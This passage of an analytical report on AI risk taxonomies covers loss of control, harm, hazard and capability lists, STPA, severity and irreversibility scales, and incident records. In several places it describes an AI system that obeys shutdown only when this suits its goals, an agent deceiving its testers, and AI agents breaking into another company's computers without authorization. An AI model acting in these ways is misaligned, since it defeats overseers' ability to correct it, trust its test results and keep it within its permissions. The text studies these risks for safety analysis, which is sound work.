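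The best reply is that delegation alone is not loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions able to change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A firm whose payroll software calculates every salary has not lost control, because it can change supplier and its accountants still understand the sums. The benefits agency's first wrongful refusals are likewise failures of ordinary automation. Once an elected government cannot carry out its reform, the term "loss of control" is more reasonable, though it applies to one agency in one country rather than to humanity.

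This reply separates gradual loss of control from ordinary automation, but the gradual case still does not fit the narrow definition exactly. Bengio and colleagues refer to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, whereas each program in the example may follow the rules that officials gave it. Nobody can any longer control the combined effect of the software, the tribunal, the ministry and the tax system. Someone could accept that this is dangerous and still prefer to call it disempowerment. A separate name would help in practice, since an emergency team might isolate a rogue system but could not switch off a benefits system that millions of people depend on.

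Useful measures against gradual loss of control come much earlier. For example, a law could require the agency to keep enough trained caseworkers to decide claims without the software. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because rules that sacrifice more value create stronger incentives to get around them.

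## Classifying by harm, by hazard or by capability

The benefits agency in the last example could enter each wrongful refusal in a harm taxonomy, but not its failure to train new caseworkers, because that is a cause of harm. Other lists sort causes, some by hazard and others by capability. Harms, hazards and capabilities are points on the same causal chain, so a danger may appear on all three kinds of list under different names, or on only one.

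### Two chains

Chin's chain from a capable model to mass deaths has a more detailed version for biological weapons. A developer builds and deploys a biological design tool, software that helps design biological molecules. A malicious person then uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models suggest new routes to a biological weapon, so the danger is that they make steps on known routes easier. The developer can intervene early by limiting what the tool can do, and later measures can make an epidemic less likely or less severe.

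Chin treats the capability itself as the hazard, but separating the two makes the lists easier to compare. A tool's capability becomes a hazard when people with hostile aims can access it without adequate safeguards. If the tool never leaves a secure laboratory, it has the same capability but is much less hazardous.

The same chain applies to a discriminatory hiring model. Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of its hiring decisions and uses it to rank 600 applicants for a job. The model learns to predict whom the company's managers would have chosen. Because the managers favoured men, it ranks women below equally qualified men. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which biased training data lead to discrimination in the allocation of public services.

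| Link | Biological attack | Discriminatory hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The tool can help design a dangerous pathogen | The model can predict whom past managers would have hired |
| Hazard | People with hostile aims can use the tool | Recruiters rely on a ranking that puts women below equally qualified men |
| Event | An attacker releases the pathogen | A recruiter rejects every applicant ranked below fiftieth |
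| Harm | Many people die | Qualified women lose the chance of a job |

Unlike the attack, the hiring chain doesn't require someone who wants to hurt people. Its first step, predicting managers' choices, looks harmless, and nobody compiling a list of dangerous capabilities would include it.

Some harms fit the chain poorly. In Chin's pathway for environmental damage, the hazard is data centres that use a lot of energy, not a capability of any model. The harm builds up continuously, so no single event triggers it. In the pathway for international conflict, the hazard is an already unstable world, and almost any event could start a war.

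### Why one list cannot replace another

Safety engineers use two kinds of diagram to trace such chains. One is the event tree, which starts with one event and branches forward to its possible outcomes. Touzet and colleagues start an event tree with the public release of a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The tree then branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. A branch ends early if attackers don't adapt the model or if defences detect the attack, so the tree has four endings, from no attack to a widespread power failure.

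A fault tree starts with one bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes. In one example, the outcome is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and the possible causes include AI-generated fake recordings, human reviewers who fail to spot them, and recommendation algorithms that spread them. Some causes have to occur together, while others are alternatives.

The table below, which is a simplified illustration, links three capabilities to four harms. Each filled cell gives one possible route.

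| Capability | Deaths | Stolen savings | Power cuts | Ruined reputations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Attack on hospital computers | Break-in at a bank | Attack on grid software | |
| Imitating a person's voice | | Fake call from a relative | Fake order to a grid operator | Forged recording |
| Giving expert laboratory instructions | Release of a toxin | | | |

Seven links connect three capabilities to four harms. Finding flaws in software leads to three of the harms, imitating a voice leads to three, and laboratory instructions lead to one. Deaths, stolen savings and power cuts each result from two of the capabilities, and ruined reputations result from one.

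An analyst could not work out those links from the lists of capabilities and harms alone. Each of the twelve cells could be filled or empty, so the same two lists fit 2^12, or 4,096, different patterns. To fill in the cells, the analyst also has to know who would use the capability, against whom, and what defences they would meet. Adding more capabilities or harms would only add more cells to fill.

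Even a complete table would be too simple. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that a capability may not be concerning until it is combined with another. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a power company's software may be little use to an attacker unless it can also trick an employee into granting access to the network.

### Harm lists need victims

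A harm list needs evidence that somebody has suffered, or at least a credible prediction that somebody will. Suppose that 350 men and 250 women applied for a job, and a company selected the top fifty, who were 35 men and 15 women. It selected 10 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women. The women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, which is below the 80 per cent threshold of the four-fifths rule, a common test in the United States for comparing such rates.

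A regulator can make this comparison without knowing how the model works and can order the company to stop using the model. A court can award compensation. The great strength of classifying by harm is that regulators and courts can act without the developer's cooperation or a theory of the cause.

But someone has to notice the harm. A rejected applicant usually sees only a rejection letter and cannot compare her ranking with anyone else's. In the biological case, the harm would be obvious once people fell ill, but by then the developer of the design tool could no longer prevent the attack by restricting the tool.

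### Hazard lists need a boundary

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
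- Non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards: specialised advice and sexual content, which are acceptable in some uses of a chatbot and not in others.

The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some simulated users ask directly for something dangerous, and others try a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of language models judges whether each response breaks the rules, and the chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

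These categories can apply without victims, and one of them explicitly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules are fairly precise. A chatbot may describe such weapons but may not help anyone make them. It may usually repeat general knowledge, but a plan of action assembled from available information does not count as general knowledge. A developer that gets a poor result in this category knows which responses to change.

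The test covers a text chatbot giving one response to one prompt. It excludes attackers who spread a weapons project over forty innocent-looking questions and AI agents that act on their own over many steps. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out hazards that emerge through longer conversations, and neither type of simulated user is an expert attacker. None of the 12 categories covers deception of testers or loss of control, which would be hard to detect from a single reply. The test also excludes the hiring model, which ranks people and does not chat, though Ghosh and colleagues discuss bias as a possible additional hazard.

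The taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". An Excellent grade is therefore evidence about how a chatbot responds to certain prompts, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could find the same information elsewhere or obtain the laboratory equipment to use it.

A wider boundary lets in more causes but makes it less clear who should deal with them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues "risk sources", roughly what others call hazards. The entries range from technical faults to things that people fail to do, and include weaknesses in the safety measures themselves. One entry covers people who handle training data, for example by labelling it, without knowing the subject. An engineer who labels everyone the company ever hired as a good candidate fits this entry,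 so the catalogue can include the cause of the discrimination, which AILuminate cannot. But Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that some categories overlap and that the list is not exhaustive. They offer it as a checklist and leave readers to choose their own taxonomy.

### Capability lists need tests

Capability lists require tests of what a model can do. The developer can run these tests before release, when it can still withhold the model or add safeguards. Several AI companies have built their safety policies around capability thresholds for this reason.

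Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds measure only the source of a risk. They cite a formula from a 2025 paper by Anna Wisakanto and others that calculates the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Suppose tests show that a model definitely has the capability, the chance of misuse in a given year is 1 in 200, and the chance that misuse causes harm is 1 in 10. The chance of harm in that year is then 1 in 2,000. If the chance of misuse were 1 in 20, the chance of harm would be ten times as high, but the test results would be the same.

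A capability list can therefore contain abilities that nobody will ever use to hurt anyone. This is acceptable for the sake of an early warning, but it makes the list's length a poor measure of danger. The tests are also imperfect, since a benchmark score may reflect several abilities at once. And a model can cause harm without any dangerous capability: the hiring model would discriminate even though tests would find no dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking.

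### Modelling the path from hazard to harm

Risk modelling tries to connect capabilities to harms. Touzet and colleagues divide it into building scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. A capability score is one input to such a model.

Murray and colleagues have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They start with attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how access to a model with a given test score would change the estimates. To use invented figures, 100 gangs that each make five attempts a year, with a 2 per cent success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $2 million of damage a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts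 and raised the success rate to 3 per cent, the damage would rise to $6 million. The true values are unknown, so in practice they use ranges and run many simulations to see how the uncertainties combine.

They intend the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well, but do not claim that it suits diffuse risks whose effects build up over time, such as labour market disruption. This probably rules out much of gradual loss of control. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, doubt that such methods can work even for the more sudden kind. There is no established way to divide the route to loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of how inclined AI systems are to escape control. Their doubts are justified on present evidence, because a figure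 for loss of control would depend almost entirely on expert judgement, whereas the cyber model can draw on years of records of real attacks.

A risk model without numbers can still be useful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that building one exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require arguments about human extinction to support each step from cause to effect separately. For a biological attack, a test showing that a tool can help design a pathogen supports only the first step. It is not evidence that an attacker could produce the pathogen or that public health measures would fail to contain it.

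### Starting from the losses

Engineers can also start from the end of the chain, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems such as aircraft. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes the steps. Analysts first identify the losses that the people concerned want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls the system, look for ways each control action could become unsafe, and work out why that might happen.

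A loss need not be an injury. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness among its examples, so the method can handle the hiring case. The loss is that a qualified woman misses out on a job because of her sex. The personnel manager controls the model by suspending it when a monthly report shows that women are doing worse. This action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The manager does not suspend the model although the report shows a disparity.
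- The manager suspends it when nothing is wrong, and recruiters go back to a more biased method.
- The manager suspends it too late, after the recruiter has sent the rejections.
- The manager suspends it for too short a time, and it returns before anyone has corrected it.

The analysts then look for possible causes, such as a report that arrives after most vacancies have closed, or one that combines all jobs and hides a disparity in one of them. The loss could occur even if the model, the report and the manager all worked as intended, so a method that looked only for faulty parts would miss such causes.

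Barrett and colleagues applied STPA to loss of control in December 2025. They examined each part of a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system, looking for causes of failure. In one of their scenarios, the system has different goals from those its designers intended and obeys a shutdown command only when this does not interfere with its goals. In another, the operators have no adequate safety limits to enforce because regulation has not kept up with AI development. Barrett and colleagues expect commands that come too late or last for the wrong length of time to be a particular problem when the system acts much faster than the people controlling it.

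STPA can address a deceptive agent before it hurts anyone. If the agent misleads its testers about what it can do, they may approve a release that they should have stopped. The deception is therefore a cause of an unsafe action, and the analysts can recommend a second source of information that the agent cannot influence. Harm categories still help analysts decide which losses to include at the start.

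In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a generic AI company. One hazard they identify is a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The same model may therefore be hazardous in one company and acceptable in another. This definition avoids some of the difficulty of treating a capability as a hazard in itself. They also question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep pace with an agent's actions. In the public documents they studied, they found someone with the authority to expand an agent's use but nobody with matching authority to reduce it, though companies may have such a person without having disclosed it.

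The results depend on where the analysts draw the boundary. Carlucci and colleagues consider losses to the company, such as losing control of its own code, and leave mass deaths to an analysis of society as a whole. They expect other analysts using the same sources to find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues exclude systems with many AI agents or no single controller, so their study would not cover the benefits agency. They also leave open whether the method could apply to an AI system far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could contain such a system, the analysis might at least help its designers see that they should not build it.

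### The objection that AI systems often do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that promoters and critics of AI too readily assume that it works. From a database of more than 800 cases, they selected 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a system can do. In Michigan, for instance, an algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one accused man had to file for bankruptcy.

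Raji and colleagues regarded fears of losing control of a highly intelligent agent as extremely premature. They argued that such fears assume the industry can already make AI systems carry out any clearly stated objective, and that a system must work before it can be dangerous because it works too well. They accepted that the misuse of language models to produce false content was a credible threat, but thought that people who worried about it also tended to dismiss the models' practical limitations.

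The argument has influenced later work on AI risk and regulation. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists products that do not work as expected among the risks of general-purpose AI. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) recommends that American regulators focus on whether systems work, partly because regulators can then restrict AI products that attempt impossible tasks without exaggerating what AI can do.

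However, the objection is a much weaker reason to set aside capability lists in 2026 than it was in 2022. General-purpose systems can now give expert-level laboratory instructions, and AI agents have acted without authorization on real computer systems. These facts do not prove that a catastrophe is likely, but the claim that such systems do not work can no longer justify ignoring what they might do.

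The argument about loss of control also had a weakness that does not depend on recent progress, because "working" can mean either doing what the user wants or being able to affect the world. An agent told to test one company's computers might break into another company's by mistake, which would be a failure at its task but would also show that it can break into computers. A capable but unreliable system may be harder to control than one that works perfectly. Gradual loss of control does not require excellent software either. The benefits agency came to depend on a program that misjudged seasonal workers from the start.

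Raji and colleagues are still right that a company's claims about a capability are not evidence of it, and this applies to dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. Their objection also remains strong for the many systems that cause harm by failing. They found that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. The company in the example could satisfy the rule by adjusting its ranking until 20 of the 250 women reached the shortlist, but the model would still be predicting the preferences of past managers. To find out whether the model can identify good employees, the company could rank applicants without showing recruiters the results, hire by its usual method, and later check whether the higher-ranked hires did better work.

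## Severity, breadth and irreversibility

Suppose a company's hiring model rejects good applicants, its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and the company has only one team of engineers to correct both. A harm taxonomy would label the first problem an allocative harm and the second a physical harm. To decide which to correct first, the company also needs to know how badly each product hurts people, how many people it hurts, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

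### Three axes

Severity, in the narrow sense used here, is how bad a harm is for each person who suffers it. Breadth is how many people suffer it and over how wide an area. Irreversibility is how hard it is to restore what people had before. Many schemes use "severity" for the total damage, so that a thousand broken arms are more severe than one. If the number of people is a separate entry, a reader can see whether a high total comes from a few terrible injuries or many small ones. The steps in this table are only illustrative:

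| Axis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity for each person | An hour lost correcting a transcript | A lost job, or a long illness | Death |
| Breadth | A few people | Thousands of people, or one region | Millions of people in many countries |
| Irreversibility | Victims recover within weeks | Repair takes years and a lot of money | Nobody can repair the damage |

Two events that Chin compares with loss of control show that a harm can rank high on one axis and low on another. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, one large sell order set off automated trading programs, and American share indices lost almost $1 trillion and rebounded in less than half an hour. The loss was enormous and very broad, but mostly reversible. The Chilean military coup of 1973 affected one country, but 17 years of dictatorship followed, in which the regime reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured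 tens of thousands.

Irreversibility also differs from duration. An unfair benefit rule may last ten years only because nobody changes it, whereas someone can publish a stolen medical record in a second and nobody can make it secret again.

### Severity in published schemes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) grades AI events by the harm they do. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the grades, which followed a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event that leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It is a serious incident if somebody dies or any of these harms is serious. It is a disaster if it also disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed that community's or society's capacity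 to cope with its own resources.

These grades combine severity with breadth, and the steps between them are large. One death is a serious incident, and so are 5,000 deaths spread over many countries if every society keeps functioning. Because the top grade depends on the capacity to cope, the same cyberattack might be a disaster on a small island with one power station and only a serious incident in Germany. Perset and Aranda accept that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. This flexibility helps governments adopt the definitions but makes counts of serious incidents hard to compare between countries.

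Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes how the company assesses harms that its separate policy on catastrophic risks does not cover. It considers five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and on individual autonomy. For each, it looks at likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes, and how feasible it is to reduce the harm. When Anthropic developed a model that could operate computers, this analysis highlighted phishing and fraud through banking software, and the company set stricter enforcement thresholds.

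The list covers more than most harm taxonomies because it includes both the size of a harm and what can be done about it. But Anthropic has published no scales or weights with it, so two employees could both follow the framework and disagree about whether many mildly affected users or a few severely injured ones are the more urgent problem. The list is more useful for deciding what to discuss than for measuring harm.

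### Breadth in published schemes

Breadth can mean the number of victims, the area they live in or the kinds of victim. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* treats scope and geographic scale as separate dimensions of harm, alongside type, severity level and quantifiability. Chin cites a list of eleven dimensions, drawn from standards and legislation, that includes these five as well as tangibility, materialisation, reversibility, recurrence, impact and timeframe. In that list, scope means the type of entity harmed, such as a person or an organisation. A scheme could therefore record a harm's scope and geographic scale correctly and still omit the number of people hurt.

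Chin's own seven dimensions include one called "reach", which has yet another meaning:

| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause the harm |
| Competency | Whether the AI system does harm by succeeding at something or by failing |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI systems or both bring about the harm |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it |
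| Linearity | Whether the causal path is direct or involves feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to outsiders |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect |

Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized" in reach, and environmental damage as "externalized". "Internalized" is an odd label for the attacks even on Chin's definition, since most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in releasing it. Reach also doesn't measure the number of people harmed, and a reader who assumed it did would conclude that a biological attack would harm fewer people than pollution from data centres.

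Most of the seven dimensions describe causes, and Chin links their values to possible countermeasures. If harm is intentional, for example, developers can check who their customers are. If the path to harm is non-linear, analysts can use STPA, a hazard analysis method that works backwards from losses. The scheme does well at pointing to causes that someone can act on. It does not address how grave a harm is, and Chin says the work assigns neither probabilities nor severities.

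Assigning the values requires judgement even though they are not numerical. Chin describes gradual loss of control as variable in competency and order in one place, but as competent and first-order in the summary table. Two analysts working separately would probably be less consistent than a single author.

Reach also appears in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code associates systemic risk with risk that grows with a model's reach, and it lists the number of people and businesses using the model as a possible source of such risk. This number is a useful warning sign for errors that affect every user, but it is less useful for weapons, since a model with few users could still help one of them start an epidemic. The Code has a separate attribute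 for this problem, "asymmetric impact", which means that a small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

### Irreversibility and speed

The Code gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Reach and asymmetric impact belong to a further list of six contributing characteristics, and the other four are:

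- The risk increases with the model's capabilities.
- The risk can materialise quickly, possibly faster than people can respond.
- The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse, because it is permanent or because repair would take extraordinary effort, resources or time.

These descriptions are more informative than the word "severe", but the Code gives no scale for them. A company can call a risk hard to reverse without having to say whether repair would take two years or fifty.

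An assessment of irreversibility should also consider speed, because the chance of repairing damage often depends on how soon people notice it. Suppose a hospital keeps nightly copies of its records for a week, and a faulty AI system begins to alter patients' allergy information. If a nurse notices on the third day, the hospital can restore a clean copy. By the tenth day, every copy contains the error, and staff must ask thousands of patients about their allergies again. The type of harm is the same in both cases, so a taxonomy that assigned one degree of reversibility to "corrupted data" would be wrong about at least one of them.

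Irreversibility already affects legal duties. According to a law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The shorter deadline makes sense if an early warning could limit the damage, but two days into a power failure, engineers may not know whether they can repair the grid. Perset and Aranda's definitions have a similar difficulty because they count disruption of infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is serious and irreversible. A three-week power cut that engineers repair might not qualify on that ground, although any death it caused would make it a serious incident.

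*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven broad categories of harm by irreversibility. Environmental harm comes first because extinction is permanent, followed by harm to physical infrastructure and then physical or medical harm. Financial or occupational harm comes last because compensation or a new job can often make up for it. The paper also grades duration as short (temporary), medium (one to ten years) or long (generational or permanent).

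The ranking rests on the researchers' judgement, and several of their notes on duration are listed beside the wrong category. Ranking whole categories is also a problem. Physical harm includes both a sprained wrist and death, so its average position is little help to a coder assessing either. Judging each case separately is more accurate.

### Two risks with the same expected toll

The expected toll of a risk is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Two risks with invented figures illustrate the calculation. The first is a medical chatbot, used around the world, that misses the signs of serious illness. About 10,000 people die each year as a result, and this is almost certain to continue if nobody corrects the chatbot. The second is an engineered pandemic that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 100 million people.

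The chatbot and the pandemic have the same expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year (10,000 × 1 for the chatbot and 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 for the pandemic). A harm-type taxonomy records both as physical harm, and severity per victim is the same because every victim dies. Someone who knew only the type of harm and the expected toll would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

The chatbot and the pandemic differ clearly in breadth. In a world of about eight billion people, the chatbot would kill about one person in 800,000 each year. The pandemic would kill about one in 80, so most people would probably know somebody who had died. Over a century the chatbot would kill about a million people. The pandemic would have about a 1 per cent chance of happening in that time (1 − 0.9999^100), and if it did, it would kill at least a hundred times as many people as the chatbot.

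Deaths are irreversible in both cases, so the two differ in irreversibility only if the assessment also covers societies. Hospitals, schools and food suppliers keep working while the chatbot causes 10,000 deaths a year. In the pandemic, so many nurses, drivers and farm workers might die or stay at home that people would die from shortages as well as infection. Some institutions might never recover. The pandemic would therefore qualify as a disaster under the OECD's definition, and its total death toll could exceed 100 million.

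The evidence is stronger for the chatbot deaths, however. Researchers can compare death rates among people who did and did not rely on the chatbot. If the deaths are independent, chance would change the yearly total by only about 100, so a correction that halved the total would show up within a year. Nobody can check the 1-in-10,000 figure this way. A government could spend billions on prevention, see no pandemic for fifty years, and still not know whether the money had made any difference.

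These differences support different actions. The chatbot's developer should correct it immediately, because the cause is known and the developer can test the remedy. The pandemic deserves more spending than its expected toll alone would justify, because the wider collapse would add to the damage and nobody could learn from a first failure in time. How much more to spend depends on how far people trust the probability.

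### Multiplying scores

Companies often express probability and impact in words or scores. The European Commission's Code allows a qualitative matrix, for example one that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a quantitative one with ranges of percentages and financial damage. A qualitative matrix does no harm if people use it only to see which risks need attention, but it causes problems when someone turns the words into numbers and multiplies them.

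Scores of this kind are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. Suppose an analyst gives a near-certain event a probability score of 5 and subtracts one point for each tenfold fall in probability, so the pandemic scores 1. The analyst gives 10,000 deaths an impact score of 4 and adds one point for each tenfold rise, so 100 million deaths scores 8. Multiplying the two scores gives 5 × 4 = 20 for the chatbot and 1 × 8 = 8 for the pandemic. The chatbot seems two and a half times as bad, although the expected death tolls are equal.

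Adding the scores gives 9 for both, which is correct because each step stands for a factor of ten, so adding scores multiplies the quantities they represent. Words like "high" have no fixed distance between them, so even adding their scores would be unjustified. An analyst could also change the top impact score from 8 to 50 without changing the order of the steps. The pandemic's product would then be 50, and the ranking would reverse.

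Ranges are safer but can be very wide. If a cell in a matrix covers a 1 to 10 per cent chance of €1 million to €10 million of damage, the expected damage can be anywhere from €10,000 to €1 million, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Probabilities that nobody can estimate

For some risks even a range would be a guess. Suppose experts cannot say whether the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and consider the three equally likely. The expected yearly tolls are 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, which average 37,000, almost four times the middle figure. The uncertainty raises the expected toll because the highest estimate adds far more deaths than the lowest takes away.

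This is a reason for caution, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who can add an extreme figure to the list. If one more expert had proposed 1 in 10 and received equal weight, the average would have risen to more than 2.5 million. A sceptic who gave a probability of zero would have lowered the original average by only a quarter. Before anyone averages such estimates, each expert should have to explain which steps lead to the harm and what evidence supports them.

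The Code requires companies that follow it to estimate both the probability and the severity of a risk. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. For example, testers may have missed some of what a model can do, or people may learn to bypass a safeguard. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are missing or poor. A company can comply and still choose a margin that is too small, since nobody knows the correct size for loss of control.

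Labels that separate observed risks from anticipated ones can also show whether a probability comes from hospital records or from the opinions of six experts.

### Small harms to many people

Some harms are small for each person but affect a large population for a long time. Ozone depletion is an example from outside AI. In 1974 scientists proposed that chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners might destroy ozone, and Chin notes that people believe the resulting exposure to sunlight raised rates of skin cancer around the world. No single refrigerator did noticeable damage. An international agreement to phase out the chemicals came into force only in 1989.

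AI systems can do similar damage to people's finances. Suppose a credit model overcharges two million people in poor districts by $500 a year. Each loses about $42 a month, which few would notice in a loan statement, but together they lose $1 billion a year. After thirty years each has paid $15,000 too much, which might have been enough for a deposit on a house.

Khan and Prithula use "scalability" for harms that are minor individually but severe when they affect whole populations. Perset and Aranda similarly recognise that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Neither idea determines how many small losses equal one large one. Many people would say that no amount of lost money is as bad as a death, and a single total would hide from them how the two were weighed. Recording severity and breadth separately leaves that weighing to whoever has to decide.

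The coder's choice of category also affects how reversible a harm appears. If a coder files the overcharge as financial, it ranks eleventh in Khan and Prithula's ranking, as the most reversible kind of harm. If the coder focuses on the lasting gap between rich and poor districts, it becomes a social harm, which ranks sixth.

### Mass death and chronic injustice

Severity scales can prioritise mass death over chronic injustice. Deaths are easy to count, and a scale that reserves its top level for them will place discrimination lower however long it lasts. If a company spends most of its money on harms at the top level, it may never help the people its credit model overcharges. The OECD's definitions partly avoid this, because a serious violation of human rights counts as a serious incident even if nobody dies. But they have no higher grade for injustice that lasts for generations without disrupting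 society, which can happen when the injustice is part of how that society normally functions.

Adding irreversibility as a separate axis answers part of the objection. A refund of $15,000 would return the money but not the thirty years in which a family could have owned a house, or the education its children might have had. The credit model can therefore rank above an attack that shuts down every bank for a day on this axis. Khan and Prithula also say that social, cultural and political harm may last for generations, and they rank it above financial loss and damage to digital systems.

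However, death is also irreversible, so the additional axis raises lasting injustice above temporary disruption but not above mass death, which still scores highest on all three axes. Some people will also reject the assumption that injustice is serious because it is irreversible. Khan and Prithula compare eleven ethical theories and find that those based on duties or rights give irreversibility little weight. On a rights-based view, a company that rejects a woman because of her sex has wronged her even if it hires her the next day.

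A ranking on one combined score cannot satisfy both views. If the axes stay separate, a company can set a threshold for each, such as a rule that it will investigate any discrimination that has lasted more than a year. Such harm then gets attention even if a pandemic would rank higher.

### Several attributes at once

Most harm taxonomies put each case in one category, but a taxonomy can instead describe a case by several independent attributes. Chin points out that psychiatric diagnosis already combines categories with dimensions. For AI harms, the five themes could combine with the three steps on each of the three axes. A coder would then need to learn only 14 labels to give 135 possible descriptions (5 × 3 × 3 × 3), each of which would need its own entry in a single list.

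The attributes are not completely independent, since death is always irreversible for the victim. It is enough that most values can occur together. Here is how an attack with an engineered pathogen that kills 10,000 people, an agent that deceives its testers, and a permanent loss of control would look:

| Attribute | Pathogen attack | Deceptive agent found before release | Permanent loss of control |
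|---|---|---|---|
| Severity for each person | Death | None so far | Anything from lost political influence to death |
| Breadth | 10,000 people | Nobody so far | Possibly everyone |
| Irreversibility | Total for the victims, though society could recover | The developer can still withhold or retrain the agent | Total for society, by definition |
| Evidence | Past epidemics and tests of what models know | Direct observation in tests | Theory and laboratory experiments |
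| Intent | Human attackers | Hard to establish | May be absent |

The method works well for the attack. Breadth and intent now separate it from a collision caused by faulty software, which shares its theme.

The harm axes are almost empty for the deceptive agent. A coder who filled them in would have to guess what the agent might do after release, and different guesses could justify any value. Perset and Aranda partly solve this by defining AI hazards and serious hazards alongside incidents. Hazards are events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. A coder could therefore enter the agent as a hazard and record how bad the outcome could plausibly be, without claiming that anyone had been harmed. The entry should also warn readers not to rely on the agent's other test results.

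Loss of control scores highest on irreversibility because people define it as irreversible. The score is therefore not evidence that such an event is likely, or that a particular agent's escape from its test environment would be permanent. Breadth and irreversibility do help capture gradual loss of control. A population that grew richer while losing its political influence might score low on severity for each person, at least at first, but high on breadth and irreversibility. A scale limited to deaths or financial losses would miss that case.

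A scheme must also have few enough fields for people to fill in. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible criteria, 17 of them about details of the harm. They kept 29 and made only seven mandatory.

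## Incident records and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Many of the cases that people sort into harm categories come from public records of AI incidents. A taxonomy built from these records, such as the one in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, therefore reflects earlier decisions about what to record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The entries for that event show how existing records represent a case that resembles loss of control.

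### From an event to an entry

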